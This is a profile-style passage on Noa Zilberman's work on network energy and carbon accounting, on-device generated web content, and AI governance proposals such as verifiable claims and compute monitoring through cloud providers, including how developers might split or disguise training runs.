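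Carbon-aware routing doesn't help inside a data centre, where every path uses the same electricity supply. It therefore doesn't change how much electricity the accelerators use.

Idle power also makes it harder to work out how much carbon a video call or file download is responsible for. El-Zahr and Zilberman distinguish *consequential* emissions, which the traffic causes, from *attributional* emissions, which include a share of what the device would have emitted anyway. For the 134-watt switch at full load, the total is 46 watts under the first method and 180 under the second, about four times as much. Clemm, Kutscher, Zilberman and colleagues named this accounting as a subject for future research in their report on a 2024 seminar at Dagstuhl, a German computer science centre.

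### The "up to 28%" figure

According to Zilberman's Oxford profile, making network devices use power in proportion to demand can cut carbon emissions from Internet traffic by "up to 28%". The profile doesn't cite a study, but the figure matches the 27.76% that Wang and Zilberman (2025) reported for BT's network in *NetFridgeS*.

NetFridgeS slows down a switch's clock to save power. A chip's active power is roughly *P* = *C* × *V*² × *f*, where *C* is its capacitance, *V* the voltage and *f* the clock frequency, so halving the frequency halves the active power. Switches normally run at full speed because traffic arrives in bursts, and a switch that is too slow loses packets. Wang and Zilberman realised that carbon-aware routing removes some of the uncertainty about how much traffic can arrive. If it turns off six of a switch's eight links for the next half hour, the switch can run at a quarter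 of its speed and still handle the worst possible burst on the other two.

To change speed safely, the switch briefly holds its packets in memory. In tests on an FPGA prototype, this took at most 127 billionths of a second, and none of 100 million packets was lost. At the lowest traffic level, the part of the chip that processes packets used 47% less power than in the original design at the same load, and 77.74% less than in the original design at full load. Part of the larger saving comes from the lighter load.

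The carbon figures come from simulating a winter day:

| Network | Ordinary routing | CATE | CATE and NetFridgeS | Total cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BT | 147.99 kg | 133.45 kg | 106.91 kg | 27.76% |
| GEANT | 15.96 kg | 14.05 kg | 13.77 kg | 13.72% |

About a third of BT's saving comes from rerouting traffic and turning off links, which the profile doesn't mention. On GEANT the slower clock adds less than two percentage points, since CATE can turn off only 8% of the links there. Busy networks would save less. Nobody has yet built NetFridgeS into a commercial switch chip. The 28% is a good result, but it applies to a network with plenty of spare capacity and not to the Internet as a whole.

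### The Small World Web of AI

Sending less data can also reduce the burden on networks. In November 2025, Zilberman and Alexander Jackson of Oxford proposed in *The Small World Web of AI* that websites send prompts instead of generic pictures and text, and that the user's device generate the content. They credit the original idea to Tsahi Zilberman. According to the profile, an undergraduate implemented the system.

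The system needs only a small change to HTTP, the protocol browsers use to fetch pages. When the browser and server connect, each indicates whether it supports generated content. If either doesn't, the page loads normally. The server stores unique material, such as photographs of a particular hike, as ordinary files.

Zilberman and Jackson tested a page of 49 landscape photographs from Wikimedia Commons. The images came to 1,400 kB and the prompts that replaced them to 8.92 kB, a reduction by a factor of 157. The user gets different pictures with a similar meaning and can't recover the originals, so this isn't compression in the usual sense. Text shrank much less, by a factor of 3.1 for a newspaper article.

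Generating the 49 pictures took about 310 seconds on a laptop and 49 seconds on a workstation with two graphics cards. Sending the original files over a 100 Mbps connection would take about a tenth of a second.

The energy results are also poor. Zilberman and Jackson estimate that sending one large image takes about 0.005 watt-hours, while generating it took 0.21 on the workstation and 0.90 on the laptop, or roughly 40 and 180 times as much. Avoiding a transmission would save even less than 0.005 watt-hours, because that figure is an average that includes the network's idle power, most of which remains when traffic falls. They call their results "not encouraging" and say the system doesn't currently save energy.

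They still expect it to become worthwhile as models and consumer chips improve. The more immediate benefit is reduced storage. They estimate the embodied carbon of solid-state drives at 6 to 7 kg per terabyte, so needing an exabyte less would avoid 6 to 7 million kg. Website owners would also save on storage and electricity, though partly by passing the cost of generation to their users.

Zilberman and Jackson warn most strongly about personalised content. A device that generates a page could use information about its owner's background, preferences and hobbies to make the page more engaging. They worry that malicious actors could exploit this, and that it could create echo chambers even without such actors. They call it "a major concern" that developers need to address before deployment, though they note that websites can already personalise what they send. They also leave open how anyone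 would verify content that exists only on one user's device.

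## How Zilberman came to write on AI governance

Zilberman has co-written three publications on how outsiders could check or restrict what AI companies do. She isn't the lead author of any of them, and two carry a notice that authorship doesn't imply agreement with everything in the text. They are therefore weak evidence of her opinions, but they indicate that she probably came to the subject through hardware.

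### Checking what AI developers claim

By 2020 many AI companies had published ethics principles, but outsiders had few ways to tell whether the companies followed them. Zilberman and 58 co-authors looked for better ways to check in *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2020). They focused on verifiable claims, which are falsifiable statements about an AI system or its development that outsiders can check against evidence. Narrow claims are easier to verify than broad ones. For example, a company can more easily show that it follows a particular data-protection procedure than that it acts in society's interest.

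Three of the ten recommendations by Brundage and colleagues concern hardware. One is to build security features into the chips that run AI. A secure enclave is an isolated part of a chip that protects a program and its data even from someone who has broken into the rest of the machine. iPhones keep face-recognition data in one. The chip can also use a secret key to sign a statement of what it is running, which a remote customer can check. With both features, a company might be able to guarantee that a model never leaves a particular chip. In 2020 enclaves existed on ordinary processors but not on chips designed specifically for machine learning. In one test that Brundage and colleagues cite, training in an enclave raised the time per pass through the data from 12.3 to 12.9 minutes and lowered the model's accuracy from 92.4% to 90.8%.

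Brundage and colleagues also wanted AI companies to measure their compute more precisely. Companies often published the number of operations used in training, but they had no standard way to count them. Multiplying two 8-bit numbers takes much less hardware than multiplying two 64-bit numbers, yet each counts as one operation. With better figures, an auditor could compare the compute a company has with the compute it reports for a project, and ask what the rest was for. Brundage and colleagues recommended only that at least one lab try detailed accounting on a single project. They didn't want to make such reporting compulsory everywhere, because nobody knew whether a common standard was feasible.

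The remaining hardware proposal was that governments fund more compute for academics, who otherwise can't replicate or stress-test the largest models. This resembles Zilberman's later concern about unequal access to AI infrastructure.

It isn't known how much of this came from Zilberman. After the five lead authors, the names appear roughly in order of contribution, and hers is 41st. Specialists drafted the parts they knew best, but the appendix on the writing process doesn't match names to sections. Zilberman isn't among the 35 people it lists as attending the San Francisco workshop where the project began in April 2019. She probably joined after the first round of writing, when the lead authors looked for new co-authors with "complementary expertise".

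No source shows who invited her, so the explanations here are inferences. She may have been invited through Cambridge, where she was still working in 2019 and where two of the report's lead authors, Shahar Avin and Haydn Belfield, studied existential risk. The most likely reason for inviting her was her knowledge of hardware, since the report recommends that AI researchers work with computer systems researchers on measuring compute.

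Twelve of the 59 authors, including Zilberman, then wrote a shorter version for the journal *Science*. *Filling gaps in trustworthy development of AI* (Avin, Belfield and colleagues, 2021) kept the seven proposals about institutions and software but dropped all three about hardware, without giving a reason. The seven include "red teams" that attack a system to find its weaknesses, audits by third parties, rewards for people who find flaws, and a way for companies to share incident reports. Zilberman's name comes last, but the last six authors contributed equally and appear in alphabetical order.

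She therefore stayed on after the project no longer included hardware, her own specialism, which may mean that her role was never limited to it. She does seem to think people neglect hardware. In her University of Oxford profile, she writes that trustworthy AI development has many stages and that the infrastructure layer often goes unexamined.

### Compute providers as intermediaries

Discussion of AI governance returned to hardware in March 2024, when Heim, Fist and colleagues proposed in *Governing Through the Cloud* that governments regulate AI partly through compute providers, the firms that make large-scale compute available to others or to their own AI teams. In 2020, Brundage and colleagues had already called cloud providers "a promising intervention point" because each one has influence over many customers.

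The argument has three premises: frontier AI needs a great deal of compute, few firms supply it, and those firms can see enough of what customers do to help a regulator. If all three hold, a government can watch a few providers instead of searching for every developer. Airlines already do something similar when they keep passenger records, check identities and refuse boarding. Heim and colleagues give compute providers four roles:

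- A *securer* protects models, training data and other secrets from theft.
- A *record keeper* stores information on who its customers are and how much compute they use.
- A *verifier* actively checks customers' identities and whether their activity matches what they have reported.
- An *enforcer* limits or cuts off compute for customers who break the rules.

Zilberman is the last of the eight authors, who are listed in roughly descending order of contribution, and the only one not marked as a primary author. Her position doesn't mean that she was the senior researcher who supervised the work, as it would in many scientific fields.

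### How much compute, and from whom

In 2024, training a frontier model took thousands to tens of thousands of accelerators in one place, so regulators can ignore almost all of a provider's customers. But compute is an imperfect guide to danger. Lisa Lu, whose legal objections are discussed below, points out that some potentially harmful models need little compute. Training methods also improve, so a threshold fixed in law covers fewer dangerous systems over time. Heim and colleagues accept both limits. They want governments to keep revising the threshold, add other criteria such as the type of training data, and use other regulation for risks that don't come from large-scale AI.

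The supply of compute is concentrated, but partly in the companies that most need supervision. Google trains models in its own data centres, and in 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic had close financial ties to their providers, Microsoft and Amazon. A provider that checks its own AI team has little reason to report a violation. Heim and colleagues acknowledge "unusually strong incentives to collude on false reporting". They would apply the same rules to internal use, and add spot checks, protection for whistleblowers, a registry of advanced chips and possibly licences for providers. These measures could work, but the government would be inspecting the company directly, so some of the biggest developers would lack the independent intermediary that was the scheme's main attraction.

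Zilberman's own hardware research could also weaken this premise. If her group builds a server that runs large models at a thousandth of the cost, many more firms could supply that compute, and regulators would have more suppliers to supervise.

Heim and colleagues also warn that if one country acts alone, customers may move the riskiest projects to places with less scrutiny. They suggest an international body modelled on the Financial Action Task Force, which coordinates rules against money laundering. They also discuss a "club" in which the United States and its allies sell advanced chips only to countries that join the scheme. They admit that this could hurt the American chip industry and that it depends on the allies keeping their lead. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a review that cites their paper, warns that the concentration of chip manufacturing gives governments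 only a limited time to act.

Most countries have little to bargain with. Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins (2024), in *Compute North vs. Compute South*, found that six large American and Chinese cloud companies offered Nvidia's AI chips in only 30 countries in October 2023. The H100, the most powerful chip at the time, was available in nine cloud regions, eight in the United States and one in the Netherlands. The count left out private data centres and Google's own chips, so it doesn't cover all AI compute, but it suggests that only a few governments could realistically govern through the cloud.

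### What a provider can see

Heim and colleagues interviewed six commercial providers and read the privacy policies of several. They sorted the data into levels:

| Data | Examples | Already collected? | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer details | Name, payment details, internet address | Yes | Identity |
| Billing | Type and number of chips, hours of use | Yes | Type of job, amount of compute |
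| Cluster | Power use, traffic between computers | Yes | Type of job, amount of compute |
| Individual computer | How busy the chips and their memory are | By some providers | Type of job, amount of compute |
| Contents of the job | Code, training data | No | Details such as which data the model learned from |

Workload classification means inferring what kind of job a customer is running. A large training run has a recognisable pattern. It uses tens of thousands of accelerators at a fairly constant rate, the chips exchange data in regular ways, and little traffic goes to or from the Internet. A provider could detect this pattern with hand-written rules or a trained model. It could also ask customers to declare what they are running and check their answers against its measurements.

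The evidence that this works is encouraging but limited. Classifiers trained on data from an MIT computing cluster were 95% accurate at identifying which of ten model designs an AI job used. Heim and colleagues caution that the researchers ran most of the test jobs themselves, so real customers' jobs would be more varied. Even a 5% error rate may be too high. If a provider has 1,000 large jobs, 10 of which are frontier training runs, a classifier that is wrong 5% of the time would wrongly flag about 50 jobs, five for each frontier run. The follow-up investigation is therefore essential to the scheme.

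Some questions can't be answered without the customer's code or data, including what data the model was trained on, what design it has, and whether the developer ran a particular safety test. Heim and colleagues consider it unacceptable for providers to look at the code or data directly, and propose using the secure enclave instead. By 2024 Nvidia had built one into the H100, and a customer might use it to prove one fact about a job, such as the result of a safety test, while keeping everything else secret. Nobody had yet fully tested this in commercial use.

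### Counting operations

Compute accounting means measuring how much compute a job has used. The simplest version needs only the bill:

operations = number of chips × peak operations per second × seconds × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of their peak speed that the chips reach. Suppose a customer rents 20,000 H100s for 60 days, or 5.18 million seconds. Each chip can perform roughly 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, so the customer can use at most about 1.04 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations, just over the 10<sup>26</sup> at which American developers had to report a training run in 2024. But no real job keeps every chip fully busy. At 34% utilisation, the figure Heim and colleagues assume, the total falls to 3.5 × 10<sup>25</sup>.

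The provider can improve this estimate with measurements from the chips, their memory or their power supply. If these show an average utilisation of 45%, the total is 4.7 × 10<sup>25</sup>. If workload classification then shows that a third of this was used to run finished models, no training run can have used more than 3.1 × 10<sup>25</sup>.

Heim and colleagues say that reaching 10<sup>26</sup> operations in 90 days at 34% utilisation takes around 60,000 H100s. By the formula above, 60,000 chips would perform about 1.6 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations, and around 38,000 would be enough. The error makes the group of customers worth watching look smaller than it is, but it doesn't affect the method.

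### Disguising or splitting a training run

A customer who wants to avoid oversight could make training look like something else, for instance by leaving chips partly idle or using unusual number formats. Heim and colleagues reply that this wastes compute, and that on a run costing tens of millions of dollars the waste may be too expensive. A government or a rich criminal group might still pay. But these disguises mainly defeat attempts to classify the workload. It is very hard to falsify how many chips a customer rented and for how long, so the bill still gives an upper limit on the compute used.

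Splitting the run among providers is harder to counter. If a developer uses 38,000 H100s for 30 days at each of three providers in turn, each provider counts only about 3.3 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations. Heim and colleagues therefore want providers to record the rate of use as well as the total, since a developer working at that rate would reach the threshold in 90 days. They add that each new generation of models needs about ten times more compute than the last, so a developer would have to split the run among more than ten providers to stay under a threshold set just above current models. That argument holds for a run of 10<sup>27</sup> operations, but a run of 2 × 10<sup>26</sup> would need only three providers. Providers would have to share information to detect the split run, which could raise problems with competition law.

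The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published two papers on these questions in May and June 2026, one on whether distributed training undermines compute governance and the other on detecting hidden training from signals that the chips give off.

### Privacy and the US Constitution

Another objection is that the government may have no right to the information. In *Compute Monitoring*, a student article in the *Harvard Journal of Law & Technology*, Lu (2025) considers two parts of the US Constitution.

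The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches, but it generally doesn't protect information that people hand over to a business. In 1979 the Supreme Court applied this rule to the numbers a caller dials, which the phone company records, and distinguished them from the conversation. Lu argues that usage logs and the amount of compute a customer buys are like the dialled numbers, while encrypted training data is like the conversation. The courts haven't settled how far the amendment protects data in the cloud.

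The First Amendment limits the government's power to make people speak. Courts usually allow it to demand plain, uncontroversial facts from a business if providing them isn't too burdensome. Lu thinks the size and date of a training run would qualify. A provider's opinion on whether a model could help hackers might not, and courts probably wouldn't uphold an order to write software that breaks the provider's own encryption.

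Compute accounting looks fairly safe on this analysis. Heim and colleagues had already rejected the most intrusive options. Workload classification is less certain, because Lu warns that a duty to build new tools for scrutinising customers' training could be too burdensome. Lu also concedes that the scheme becomes less useful as regulators learn less from it.

### What became of the law

Heim and colleagues built their case study on Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023. It required developers to report training runs above 10<sup>26</sup> operations, and owners of very large clusters to report the clusters' locations. The cluster threshold was 10<sup>20</sup> operations a second, or about 100,000 H100s, so the owner of a 38,000-H100 cluster would not have had to report it, even though it could have trained a reportable model. The order also required compute providers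 to report foreign customers who trained large models. It set out no method for checking developers' reports, and Heim and colleagues wanted compute providers to help check them and to report on domestic customers too.

President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. A year earlier, the Commerce Department had proposed a rule that would have made American providers verify the identity of foreign customers and report those customers' large training runs. Lu still described the rule as a draft in autumn 2025. The revocation removed the basis for reporting training runs but not necessarily the basis for checking identities, because the rule also rested on an order from Trump's first term.

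None of the laws Lu discusses makes compute providers verifiers or enforcers for AI. The EU's AI Act uses a compute threshold, but it regulates models rather than compute providers. The EU also requires large data centres to report their energy use, but this record keeping serves a different purpose. On this evidence, no law in force in late 2026 creates the scheme Heim and colleagues proposed, although a rule issued since Lu wrote could have changed that.

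### Policy roles and recent work

Zilberman is a Faculty Affiliate of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a university group that studies the risks of AI and how to govern it. Robert Trager, who co-directs the group, is a primary author of the 2024 paper *Governing through the cloud*. Lennart Heim and Janet Egan presented the paper at an event listed on the initiative's page for it, and Zilberman discussed it on a panel with Trager and Vili Lehdonvirta. The event probably took place on 26 April 2024, the date on the ticket link, though the page is dated 17 December.

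She also advises the British government. The University of Oxford lists her as a member of the College of Experts, a pool of outside specialists, at the Department for Culture, Media and Sport from January 2022 to June 2024, and at the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology since July 2024. She has also sat on infrastructure advisory groups for two public research funders. The list doesn't describe her advice, and the funders' groups deal with computing for research rather than AI regulation.

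There is little sign of governance work by Zilberman since then. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), written for the Initiative, covers how countries could check each other's compliance with AI agreements. Its 27 authors include Amro Awad, who co-leads the ARIA hardware project with Zilberman, but not Zilberman herself. The University of Oxford's *Media and Outreach* page for her group includes press coverage of the 2020 and 2021 publications but nothing on governance from 2025 or 2026. She may have given unrecorded talks or advice. The closest thing in print is the warning about personalised content in her November 2025 paper on AI-generated web pages.
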